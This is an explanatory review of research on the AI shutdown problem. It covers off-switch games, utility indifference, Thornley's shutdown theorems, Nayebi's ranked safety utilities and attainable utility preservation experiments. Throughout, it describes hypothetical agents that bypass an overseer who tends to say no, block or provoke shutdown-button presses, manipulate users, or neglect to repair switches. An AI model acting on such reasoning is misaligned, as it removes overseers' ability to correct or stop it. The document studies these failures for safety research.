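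In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) considered bell curves and this pattern of error too restrictive. They modeled a person who errs as a rational person who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her, which let their analysis cover any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. The robot's best choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the person's reliability in each case.

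The two kinds of mistake affect the robot's deference differently. Suppose a lenient owner approves every good plan and half of the bad ones, while a nervous owner stops every bad plan and half of the good ones. At a confidence of 0.6, the robot should wait for either owner, since waiting is worth 4 with the lenient owner and 3 with the nervous one, while cutting at once is worth 2. At 0.95, cutting at once is worth 9, waiting for the lenient owner is worth 9.25, and waiting for the nervous owner is worth 4.75. A confident robot will therefore keep consulting an owner who nearly always says yes and bypass one who says no whenever she is in doubt, even though someone worried about dangerous machines would want the nervous owner to supervise it.

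In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a long series of orders instead of a single decision. At each step the person orders an action, sometimes the wrong one, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. The robot treats each order as evidence of how much she cares about features of an action, such as its cost or noise. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is rational. If she sometimes errs, a robot that acts on its estimate of her preferences can do better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying.

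They also ran simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. The robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. The orders no longer controlled it, since it would have done the same things without them. The more irrational the person was, the more the robot eventually gained by acting on its own judgment, though it took longer to learn from her noisier orders.

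None of this is bad for the person if the robot has understood her correctly. Milli and colleagues accept that a self-driving car should sometimes refuse a command, for instance when a child accidentally turns on manual driving.

### When the machine has the wrong model

A robot may wrongly disobey if its model leaves out a feature that people care about. Suppose an owner cares about noise, but the robot's model contains only cost and speed. When she orders it to use the slow, expensive, quiet mower, no combination of preferences in its model makes this the best choice, so the robot treats a sensible order as a mistake and ignores it. When Milli and colleagues simulated robots with missing features, the robots obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot would have. Adding irrelevant features made robots more obedient, but the robots still gained the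 full advantage of autonomy in the end.

Milli and colleagues concluded from this that designers should err toward giving a robot too rich a model of human preferences rather than one that is too simple. They also proposed a way to test the model. The robot obeys its first orders unconditionally (ten in the simulations) and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order had been its only evidence. With a good model, it should nearly always find that it would have. If it doesn't, it should keep obeying. The test relies on a simple method of estimating preferences, which picks the ones that best explain the orders. The theoretically optimal robot lacks the property that makes the test work and is also more sensitive to errors about how rational the person is.

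Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered a more basic fault. His machine chooses between a modest plan worth 1 and an ambitious plan worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely preferences the person has. The machine doesn't know which she has. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the machine values the disastrous outcome at +54 rather than −50.

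The faulty machine is uncertain about the person's preferences, as recommended in the off-switch game, but this doesn't help. It assigns the ambitious plan a value of either 2 or 54, both higher than 1, so nothing she could teach it about her preferences would change its choice. If she tells it to shut down partway through, it carries on. This disaster happens in 5 percent of cases and lowers the value she gets by 2.5 on average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so she would be better off without the machine, whatever instructions she gives.

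Carey then tried some fixes. If programmers hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the person can order the modest plan and press the button if the machine starts the ambitious one. This earns 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if there is a route on which the button doesn't work, a faulty machine takes it. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes working machines shut down too, which makes them useless. Utility indifference, which tries to make the machine value shutting down and continuing equally, worked when avoiding the button left the machine slightly worse off and failed when avoiding it left the machine slightly better off.

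Milli and colleagues' obedience test can also fail. Carey describes a machine that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the person repeatedly choose the good action, predicts her choices perfectly, and passes the test, but then performs the bad action forever.

Carey's machine doesn't contradict the original theorem, which assumes that the machine draws correct conclusions about the person's preferences from the evidence. He objects that people want an off switch precisely for when such assumptions fail. Carey notes that a wrong prior (the machine's beliefs before it sees any evidence) would cause the same trouble, and this may sound less contrived than a sign error in exactly the wrong place. Reasoning about every possible world and every possible set of preferences is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, any of which could exclude the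 truth.

### When deference is guaranteed

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, attempted to state in general terms when an agent leaves people in control. Their running example is a chatbot that wants to keep a user talking. It first decides whether to manipulate the user. The user then either asks it to stop or doesn't, and the chatbot decides whether to comply. An assistance agent, one that maximizes the person's utility while learning what it is, will shut down whenever it should if four conditions hold together:

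- It can work out the person's values with certainty from what it observes.
- Its own decision determines whether it shuts down.
- The person never asks for shutdown when it would be better for the agent to continue.
- The agent knows everything that the person observes, apart from the person's values.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an agent may behave well without them. They are also very demanding, since working out someone's values with certainty is most of the alignment problem. The fourth condition also removes one of the main reasons for having a switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that a machine that knew a person's utility function exactly could still make a disastrous choice, because she might know some fact that it didn't.

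Together, the four conditions guarantee what Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment, meaning that the agent shuts down whenever this would be better for the person, but they don't guarantee obedience. A shutdown-aligned chatbot could manipulate the user into giving the wrong instruction and then do the opposite. It would stop exactly when the user's real interests required it, but the user would have no control over it. To get a weak form of obedience, Carey and Everitt add further requirements. The agent must not shut down indiscriminately or have made itself so indispensable that stopping it does harm, and whenever the person asks it to stop, it must consider it possible that stopping is better. They conclude that assistance agents meet all these assumptions only in "restricted circumstances".

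One of their counterexamples shows how manipulation can arise without any hostility. A person has one of three preferences and reports it honestly. If the agent manipulates her, her report shifts by one place, so that she reports the second preference when she holds the first, and so on. In this example, an agent that knows about the shift gains slightly by manipulating her and decoding her report. But some people may be immune to the manipulation. If the agent wrongly assumes that a person is susceptible, it misreads her accurate report, and its expected score is −2/3. An agent that left the person alone and did as she said would score 2/3 with either type of person.

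Carey and Everitt also offer an algorithm that guarantees control by constraining the agent to pursue its task only in ways that keep it obedient, keep the person alert to trouble, and leave shutdown harmless. Checking the last two conditions requires knowing the person's utility function. They acknowledge that developers who had that function could simply build an agent to maximize it.

### When the machine sees more than the person

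In the original game, the owner knows everything relevant about the tree. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player information that the other lacks. In its main example, an AI assistant has code that will delete some files for a user. The code suits either an old or a new operating system. The assistant can see which type of code it has but doesn't know which system the user is running. The user knows the system but can't see the code. All four combinations of code and system are equally likely.

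| User's system | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user can't tell which type of code it has. On version 1.0 the code would do more harm than good on average, so the user says no, and on version 2.0 the user says yes. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is the best the pair can do. The assistant then bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant shares the user's goals exactly.

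Garber and colleagues proved that the original result still holds when the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. The machine then loses nothing by always waiting, even if neither of them knows everything. But the pair also loses nothing if the machine never waits, provided the machine knows everything relevant that the person knows.

Deference can decrease as the person learns more. In a variant of the game with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a user who can see only the first digit of the version number gets an assistant that always asks. When the user can see the whole number, the best assistant asks about only one of the two types of code and runs the other without permission. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the machine send messages can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which a machine that always waited would almost never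 wait once one possible message was added.

This happens because a question carries information. If an assistant asks only about new-style code, the user can infer from the question what type of code it is. An assistant that always asks can't convey anything this way. Yet similar results appeared even when the user ignored this information, so designers can't solve the problem just by assuming less sophisticated users. Always deferring is optimal again if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, but that is hard to arrange when it has read ten thousand pages.

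Garber and colleagues kept the assumption that asking the owner doesn't reduce the payoff. They say Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the original game's main results depend on this assumption. In the tree example, a robot with a confidence of 0.95 gains at most 0.5 by waiting. If interrupting the owner reduces the payoff by more than that, the robot should go ahead without asking, even if she never makes mistakes.

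Finally, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain of learning our actual preferences. The second reason, doubt about whether a person's choice reveals her preferences, works much like the error rate e. The first is more fundamental, because it concerns the kind of agent that the theorem describes. An agent that maximizes expected utility and updates its beliefs in the standard way will always find free information worth having. Other theories of rational choice, including some that allow for risk aversion, permit an agent to refuse free information, and no one has shown that training produces agents of the standard kind.

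### Special cases or likely ones

A defender of the off-switch game can reply that these papers show when deference holds. The original theorem was conditional, and none of the counterexamples contradicts it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues included human error from the start and named wrong models and repeated decisions as subjects for later work. They also warned that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed, and only then decide. Russell, who co-wrote the original paper, also co-wrote the papers on obedience and on partial observability. The work has also produced usable advice, such as erring toward giving a machine too many features rather than too few. Even Carey concluded that it seemed quite feasible to describe an adequate design within the CIRL framework.

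The reply is right about the mathematics. The theorem refutes the claim that every rational agent with a goal must resist shutdown, and no later result has changed that. Thorstad can therefore fairly cite it against a failure result that depends on a claim that general. The theorem gives less support to the hope that uncertainty will keep real machines under control, because that depends on whether those machines will be among the cases where uncertainty leads to deference.

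The counterexamples are also toy models, and Carey chose his 10 percent and his −50 to make a point, so they don't show how often deference fails. But the theorem requires a reliable person, a correct model, no drawback to asking questions and no relevant private information on the machine's side, all at once, whereas a counterexample requires only one of these conditions to fail. In practice most of them will fail. People who approve complicated plans make mistakes, and their time is limited. As Garber and colleagues point out, a very capable machine is likely to observe more than its supervisors, and such machines are the ones that make shutdown a worry. For capable machines doing difficult work, then, failures of deference look like the norm.

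But a failure of deference isn't always a disaster. The file-deleting assistant and the car that ignores a toddler both bypass their users because this serves the users better. In Carey's example, the machine bypasses the person because it is wrong about what she wants. Both kinds of machine calculate that they are helping, and those calculations don't reveal which kind is mistaken. The supervisor may not be able to tell either. If she presses the switch and the machine ignores her, the theorem doesn't show whether the machine has detected something she missed or has a sign error.

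Designers could build in extra doubt, so that the machine never becomes confident enough to ignore people. But too much doubt makes a machine less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss was larger when their robot had more actions to choose from, so versatile machines would probably lose the most usefulness. Extra doubt also helps only if it is about the right things. Carey's faulty machine would ignore the person however uncertain it was about her preferences, because the error was in a part of the program that this uncertainty did not cover. Carey suggested a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the program is wrong. The machine must then have no reason to remove or avoid the module, and uncertainty about human preferences may not ensure this if the machine's model is wrong.

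## Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

An agent has no reason to remove its off switch if it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone uses the switch. Utility indifference is meant to create this expectation by compensating the agent for whatever it would lose by shutting down. Unlike the off-switch game, the method doesn't require the agent to want to serve anyone. The agent can keep a goal that its designers got wrong, as long as the compensation is right.

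### Compensation for shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it was turning against humanity. Such an AI would normally have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it misbehaved. If it valued being blown up as highly as succeeding, it would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

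Armstrong's construction ties the explosion to a chance event, preferably a quantum measurement, with result 1 or 0. The explosives go off if the result is 1. Call the AI's original utility u. In worlds where the result is 1, Armstrong replaces u with

v = u − U₁ + U₀,

where U₁ and U₀ are the average utilities of the worlds that share the same history up to the measurement and then have result 1 or 0. Everywhere else, v equals u. The two results now have the same average value, so the AI behaves the same way before the measurement whatever the odds are. In effect, it plans as if the explosives will fail.

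Designers could get the same behavior by changing the AI's probabilities instead of its utilities, so that it really believed the explosives would fail. The forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* warns against this because the AI would then believe impossible things, and a superintelligent one might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs and try to change them back.

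In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues applied the idea to a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The agent has one utility function, U_N, for normal operation and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down.

Simply switching from one utility function to the other doesn't work. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from normal operation and 2 from shutdown, and the programmers are 50 percent likely to press the button. Its expected utility is then 6. If blocking the button lowers its utility by 1, it can expect 9, so it will block it. If the designers raise the value of shutdown to 20, the agent will instead give up some utility to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues warn that it might even deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it.

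They therefore add a compensating term, f, to U_S:

f = (expected U_N if nobody presses the button) − (expected U_S if somebody does).

In the example, f is 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent expects 10 whether or not someone presses the button. Blocking the button would reduce that to 9, so the agent leaves it alone. Once someone has pressed the button, the agent can't change f, so it does best by shutting down, which U_S rewards.

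### What indifference leaves out

Soares and colleagues also showed that this agent will not make even a small effort to keep its shutdown working. In their example, the agent writes software for the heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose it can make the machinery stop safely when someone presses the button, but the extra effort lowers its utility by 0.01. If it doesn't make that effort, the machinery keeps moving after a shutdown, an outcome to which U_S assigns −1,000.

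| | Value if unpressed | U_S if pressed | Compensation f | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the machinery stoppable | 9.99 | 2 | 7.99 | 9.99 |
| Skips the work | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent skips the work because the compensation grows by exactly enough to cancel the severe penalty that U_S puts on unstoppable machinery. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens no matter how small the saving or how large the damage. For the same reason, the agent wouldn't replace a worn contact in the button for 0.01. A new contact would only make a press more likely to get through, which the agent doesn't value.

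An agent that merely doesn't resist shutdown is therefore far from fully corrigible. Soares and colleagues list four minimum requirements for full corrigibility.

| A corrigible agent must | Does the indifferent agent do this? |
|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off | It shuts down on command and won't pay to block the button. Other alterations would need their own compensation. |
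| Not manipulate or deceive its programmers | Only in part. It has no reason to pay for a different chance of a press, but it can gain by linking presses to bad news. |
| Tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage | No. It gives up nothing for a working button. |
| Preserve people's ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds new agents | No. It accepts no inconvenience to make them stoppable. |

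The problem with bad news arises because the agent plans as if nobody will press the button. Suppose it values heads on a coin toss at 10 and tails at 0. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value without a press is then 10, and the compensation raises the value with a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. A more capable agent might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever a project went badly, so that people would shut it down. It would also have a reason to change programmers who tended to shut it down after what it considered good news.

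Armstrong's 2010 arrangement seems to avoid the coin trick because it compares only worlds with the same history. Engineers could build a device in which the button triggers a quantum measurement that nearly always leads to shutdown. The agent's compensation after tails would then depend on how it would have done after tails, which is 0. But the agent would still plan as if the device would fail, so it would still not give up anything to make the construction machinery stoppable. Armstrong expected that an indifferent AI would normally keep its indifference when it rewrote itself, but cautioned that this was not automatic. Soares and colleagues report that a later version of Armstrong's method solves the problem with successors but makes agents act as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

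Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry on an explanatory website, describes the full target as an agent that wants to preserve the switch but wants neither to prevent nor to cause its use. Soares and colleagues doubted that any simple combination of U_N and U_S could achieve this. Until someone uses the switch, their agent behaves exactly like one that cares only about U_N, and such an agent has no reason to devote resources to its own shutdown. If it did, designers would have to decide how much it should use. They can't tell it to put preserving the switch above everything else, since it might then use up valuable resources checking the switch again and again.

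The safety proof depends on the compensating term, which designers would struggle to supply. They need access to the agent's utility function, which Armstrong assumes, and a way to keep the compensation accurate as the agent's prospects change. For example, an agent that wins the lottery has more to lose from shutdown. Designers also need U_S, a description of safe shutdown, and Soares and colleagues say it is unrealistic to assume they have one. On a half-finished building site, for instance, stopping every crane at once could endanger the people nearby. Developers who train a neural network can add a compensating term to its training reward, but they can't simply write one into the goals the network ends up with.

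### Thornley's shutdown theorem

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* emphasizes that the 2015 results follow straightforwardly from expected utility maximization, so a designer might hope to avoid them by building a different kind of agent. But *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves a failure result that covers a wider class of agents and doesn't require them to have a utility function.

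Thornley's agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Its choice affects the probability that the button is pressed, but not what happens afterward in either case. That probability might be 50 percent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 percent if it tries to prevent a press, and 90 percent if it tries to cause one.

The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent. A "prospect" here is a set of possible futures with a probability for each.

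- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other prospects are available.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the prospect it likes better.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves from one prospect to another that it likes equally well.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose at the next step and working backward from there.
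- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the future it expects if the button isn't pressed to the one it expects if it is will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. The last assumption makes the futures that follow the three actions equally good apart from whether the button is pressed. The actions then differ only in how likely they make the preferred future, so the agent picks the one that makes it most likely.

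Thornley's second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such preferences. If they rarely did, the first theorem would matter little. The third theorem states that agents patient enough to be useful will give something up now to influence the shutdown button later, and that more patient agents will give up more. A long planning horizon therefore makes an agent more useful for large projects but also more willing to make sacrifices to control its off switch.

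The first theorem doesn't apply to a perfectly compensated agent, because the agent has no preference about the button. But if f in the example is 7.99 instead of 8, the agent slightly prefers that nobody press the button, and by the theorem it will tamper if it loses no utility by doing so. A small loss would be enough to stop it, since lowering the chance of a press from 50 to 10 percent gains it only 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. Soares and colleagues note that approximate compensation may be enough while manipulation is hard, but that the compensation has to become more exact as manipulation gets easier. Manipulation presumably does get easier as agents become more capable.

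Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, in which an agent has no preference between two options and may still have none after one is slightly improved. For example, someone torn between two careers may stay torn after one employer offers an extra ten dollars a year. Such a gap would be more robust than exact compensation. Researchers have since tried to train agents that are neutral about how long they run.

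Designers can rely on a safety result only if all its assumptions hold, but they can escape a failure result by making just one of its assumptions false. Thornley presents the theorems partly as a guide for doing this. For each assumption, designers can ask whether they could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help. On a first look, Thornley found no assumption for which both answers were clearly yes. The obvious candidate is the last assumption, since an agent with a strong aversion to tampering would leave the button alone, but Thornley argues that such an aversion would be difficult to train.

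### What a shutdown request changes

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doesn't dispute the proof but argues that it leaves out the most important event, somebody asking the agent to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, who has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but he drops it when Thorstad tells him to, so what he prefers without the command is a poor guide to what he prefers after hearing it.

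Thorstad adds an earlier step to Thornley's model, in which a person may request a shutdown. The request gives the agent evidence that something may go badly wrong if it continues. Suppose the agent values continuing at 10 and stopping at 2. If the agent concludes from the request that continuing carries a 2 percent chance of a disaster worth −1,000, the value of continuing drops to 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, so the agent now prefers to stop. All six assumptions can still hold, and Thornley's theorem then implies that the agent will try to bring about its own shutdown.

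The request can also change what the agent cares about more directly. An agent that respects people's wishes will see a difference between tampering with a button and tampering with it after someone has asked the agent to stop, even if the consequences are the same. This agent violates the sixth assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its aversion to tampering follows from a general respect for what people want, so nobody has to train that aversion separately.

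Thorstad's objection succeeds against its target, the use of the theorem in arguments for existential risk. Those arguments need agents that keep resisting shutdown even when people urgently warn them of a catastrophe. Such agents would have to be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, and the theorem gives no reason to expect either. Thornley does argue that it will be hard to create agents that always do what we want, but an agent could fall well short of that and still stop when warned that it is about to kill everyone.

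The objection is less helpful to someone designing an off switch. The change in beliefs works only if the agent already cares about the outcome that people fear and treats their request as evidence about it. The off-switch game relies on the same mechanism, which fails under the same conditions. Carey's machine with the sign error would learn from the request that a person expected a disaster, but it would value that disaster at +54. Respect for people's wishes would solve the problem more directly, but Thornley proposes a shutdown button because developers may fail to instill that respect, and Thornley's theorem describes what happens in that case.

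### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to meet the requirements of the 2015 paper by giving the agent several goals and ranking them. The construction is called lexicographic, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The agent's five utilities, from the most to the least important, are:

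1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells people is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well the agent could pursue various other goals, adapted from attainable utility preservation.
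5. The task, whose value always lies between −B and B.

The agent multiplies each utility by a weight and adds up the results. Nayebi gives inequalities that the weights must satisfy so that no gain in lower-priority utilities can outweigh a violation of a higher-priority one. For example, if B is 10 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.5, weights of 73, 50, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy the inequalities. Acting without approval then lowers the agent's total by 2 × 73 = 146 points. Lying less, having less impact and doing better at the task could raise it by at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 points, so the agent waits for approval.

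Nayebi proves that in a single round of an off-switch game, every optimal agent of this kind waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, minimizes its impact, and then does the task as well as it can. This holds however irrational the person is and whatever each side knows. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, Nayebi's assistant would always ask. If it had no way to describe the code, always asking would reduce the average payoff from 7/4 to 1, a considerable safety tax. If it can truthfully tell the user which type of code it has, the user can make the right choice every time, and the average payoff rises to 2.

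The agent is guaranteed to defer if it values waiting more than everything ranked below it combined, an assumption designers can easily state. But the guarantee covers only waiting. In Nayebi's example, a careless overseer approves everything. The agent proposes an action worth −2 when shutting down would be worth −1, gets approval, and goes ahead, doing harm even though it behaved corrigibly. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi also has to assume that the overseer stops the agent whenever stopping looks better.

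Nayebi works from a separate list of five conditions in the 2015 paper, which covers successors but doesn't mention repairs. The switch-access penalty depends on the size of the change in either direction, so, read literally, it penalizes an agent for fixing a broken switch as much as for breaking a working one. The agent's successors are corrigible because Nayebi assumes that each one inherits the same five utilities. Designers could enforce this for copies that the agent launches through an official command. That would be harder for the construction software in Soares and colleagues' example, which the agent writes as part of its ordinary work and which might control machinery for months.

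Inspecting the successors would not completely solve this. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if a certain program finishes. A procedure that could always predict the misbehavior could also tell whether any program finishes, which computer scientists have long known to be impossible. Inspectors can still check a limited number of steps, and Nayebi shows that they could do so efficiently without seeing an agent's private data.

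Nayebi also justifies separating the utilities with a failure result, which states that no agent maximizing a single stream of reward can meet all five conditions in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, one action lets the agent replace all its future rewards with a number more than twice as large as any it could otherwise earn, and the agent unsurprisingly takes it. But Nayebi's own agent also adds its five utilities into one number and maximizes the total. The number of goals is therefore not the only difference between the safe and unsafe agents, because the game used to prove the safety guarantee has no action that lets the agent overwrite its own rewards. A fair comparison of the two results would put both kinds of agent in the same environment.

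The guarantee becomes much weaker over many rounds. An agent might accept a penalty now if it led to enough reward later, so Nayebi requires the safety margins to exceed whatever the agent could gain later. Nayebi acknowledges in an appendix that a larger weight on deference can achieve this only if the discount factor γ is below 1/2. At that rate, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one.

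The other margins require an even lower γ. If the weight on low impact is 1, its margin can be at most 1, while the inequalities require the four safety weights to total more than 4.5. Nayebi's bound on future rewards is 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that includes those weights, so it exceeds 9γ/(1 − γ). The bound can stay below 1 only if γ is less than 0.1. Such an agent would give little weight to anything beyond its next step, whereas most valuable projects take many steps. Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards to allow a higher γ, but the safety margins come from the same rewards, so clipping could shrink the margins too.

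Errors also add up over rounds. Nayebi's limit on the probability of a violation grows in proportion to the errors in the agent's learned utilities and planning, but it also includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each round. With γ below 0.1, this factor exceeds a billion after ten rounds, so the limit is informative only if the errors are extremely small. The errors in the learned utilities must also be small in every possible situation, not just on average. Developers can measure average error on test data, but an agent may still badly misjudge the rare situation in which lying or disabling a switch would benefit it.

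Nayebi describes the remaining work as ordinary machine learning and names several gaps. The signals for honesty and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, or a few thousand words, and developers would need richer data to extend them to agents that use tools for hours. The weights are fixed but should adapt when γ approaches 1 or the agent becomes very uncertain. Extending the impact penalty to robots and programs that write code, which can choose from an enormous range of actions, is also unfinished.

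In an online discussion of the construction, one reader objected to ranked preferences in general. An agent that maximizes expected value under a strict ranking considers its second goal only when its options are exactly tied on the first, which almost never happens in a complicated world. If its first goal were a working switch, the agent might spend all its time raising the switch's reliability from 99.9999 percent to 99.99991 percent and never start on its task. The reader concluded that such an agent would need a very short horizon and near-certainty about how its actions affect its first goal.

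Nayebi replied that the four safety utilities are tests of a single step, not long-term goals. The agent passes the deference test by waiting, whatever happens afterward, and only the task requires it to look far ahead. The reader agreed that the formal agent avoids the problem, but thought it would be hard to build a real AI that was suitably shortsighted about safety. A single-step test also can't detect a danger that develops over many steps, each with little effect. Nayebi's longer game includes a measure of gradual loss of control, but designers have to set the risk of each action, so they would have to know in advance which harmless-looking actions were dangerous.

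## Low impact and power: two opposite results from similar mathematics

The low-impact goal in Nayebi's construction comes from attainable utility preservation, a method that Alexander Turner developed with colleagues at Oregon State University and Berkeley. Turner also led the work on the power-seeking theorems, and his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, covers both. The safety result and the failure result both use what Turner calls attainable utility, which is how well an agent could do at a given goal if it did its best from now on. The low-impact method penalizes an agent for changing this quantity, while the theorems define power as its average over many goals. Because the mathematics is so similar, nobody can reasonably accept one result and reject the other just for being abstract. But the formulas may not capture what people ordinarily mean by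 "impact" and "power".

### Attainable utility preservation

Designers who write a reward function usually leave something out. A factory robot rewarded for moving parts quickly might break an expensive machine in its way. The designers can correct the reward function afterward, but the machine stays broken. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked for a way to keep the agent able to do the right task later, even though nobody has specified that task. A broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the right one. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will therefore often remain able to pursue the right one.

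The designers choose N auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't trying to achieve. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value the agent could attain on goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward for an action is then

R(s, a) − (λ/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

which is the task reward minus λ times the average change in attainable value. (The 2019 version instead divides the total change by the total value attainable by doing nothing, so that the scale of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter.)

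Suppose the factory robot can fetch a part by taking a shortcut and knocking over some paint cans, or by taking a detour. The three auxiliary goals are a clean floor, painted parts and a visit to the loading dock.

| Action | Task reward | Clean floor | Painted parts | Loading dock | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Detour | 4 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 1/3 |

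Without a penalty, the robot takes the shortcut. If λ is 1, the shortcut is worth 5 − 3 = 2 and the detour about 3.67, so it takes the detour. The robot switches at λ = 3/8. If λ is above 12, even the detour's penalty exceeds its reward, and the robot stands still.

The formula penalizes gains in attainable value as well as losses. Turner and his coauthors included gains with shutdown in mind. Suppose someone is about to switch the robot off, and it could avoid this by hiding. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to pursue any goal, so hiding raises its attainable value on nearly every goal. A penalty for losses alone would not apply to that increase, but a penalty for all changes means the robot incurs a large penalty for hiding. It also incurs a large penalty for switching itself off when nobody has asked it to.

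The power-seeking theorems rely on the same fact, that staying on helps with most goals. Most agents without the penalty therefore avoid shutdown, and the penalty for doing so is large.

### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and his coauthors tested the method in five gridworlds, tiny games in which an agent moves between squares. In each game the agent could do something undesirable that its reward didn't mention:

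- push a crate into a corner, from which it couldn't retrieve the crate
- bump into a person who was pacing back and forth
- disable its off switch
- rescue a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward, then put it back on the belt to break
- block a pallet that was on its way to a person.

The agent had 20 steps and earned a reward of 1 for completing its task. The researchers deducted 2 from its score if it caused the side effect, but the agent didn't see this deduction. They used 30 reward functions made of random numbers as auxiliary goals.

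An agent that used the penalty and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the game passed all five tests. An ordinary agent failed the first three. Relative reachability, an earlier method by Krakovna and colleagues that penalizes an agent for losing access to states, failed the tests with the off switch and the vase. In the crate game, about five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. In the off-switch game, the planning agent couldn't both reach its goal and leave the switch alone, so it passed only by giving up its task. An agent that used the penalty but learned by trial and error, without a model, disabled the switch.

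These games have only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test and noted that attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could use it in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbors they have. It has billions of states, and an agent can disturb a pattern just by approaching it. The agent earned rewards for building gray cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells, which the reward ignored, with how they would have developed without the agent.

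Learning to pursue random rewards over billions of states would take far too long. So the researchers had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps, trained a small network to compress each view of the game into one number, and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. They trained agents for five or six million steps on sets of eight random levels and compared them with agents that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

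| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Task reward compared with the unpenalized agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build gray cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Build gray cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty therefore reduced performance in only one of the four tasks. The researchers suspected that in the others it accidentally guided the agent's learning. A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting layout prevented more side effects in two of the tasks, but agents trained with it earned less reward, and usually none when yellow cells appeared at random.

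Turner and colleagues tested agents on the same levels used in training. In separate runs with more levels, side effects tended to increase but stayed below those of the unpenalized agent. The researchers were surprised that the method worked well with one auxiliary goal and worse with four or eight, although more goals had helped in the gridworlds. The method is expected to work because an agent that preserves many goals will preserve the right one, so the SafeLife results support the method more than they support this explanation.

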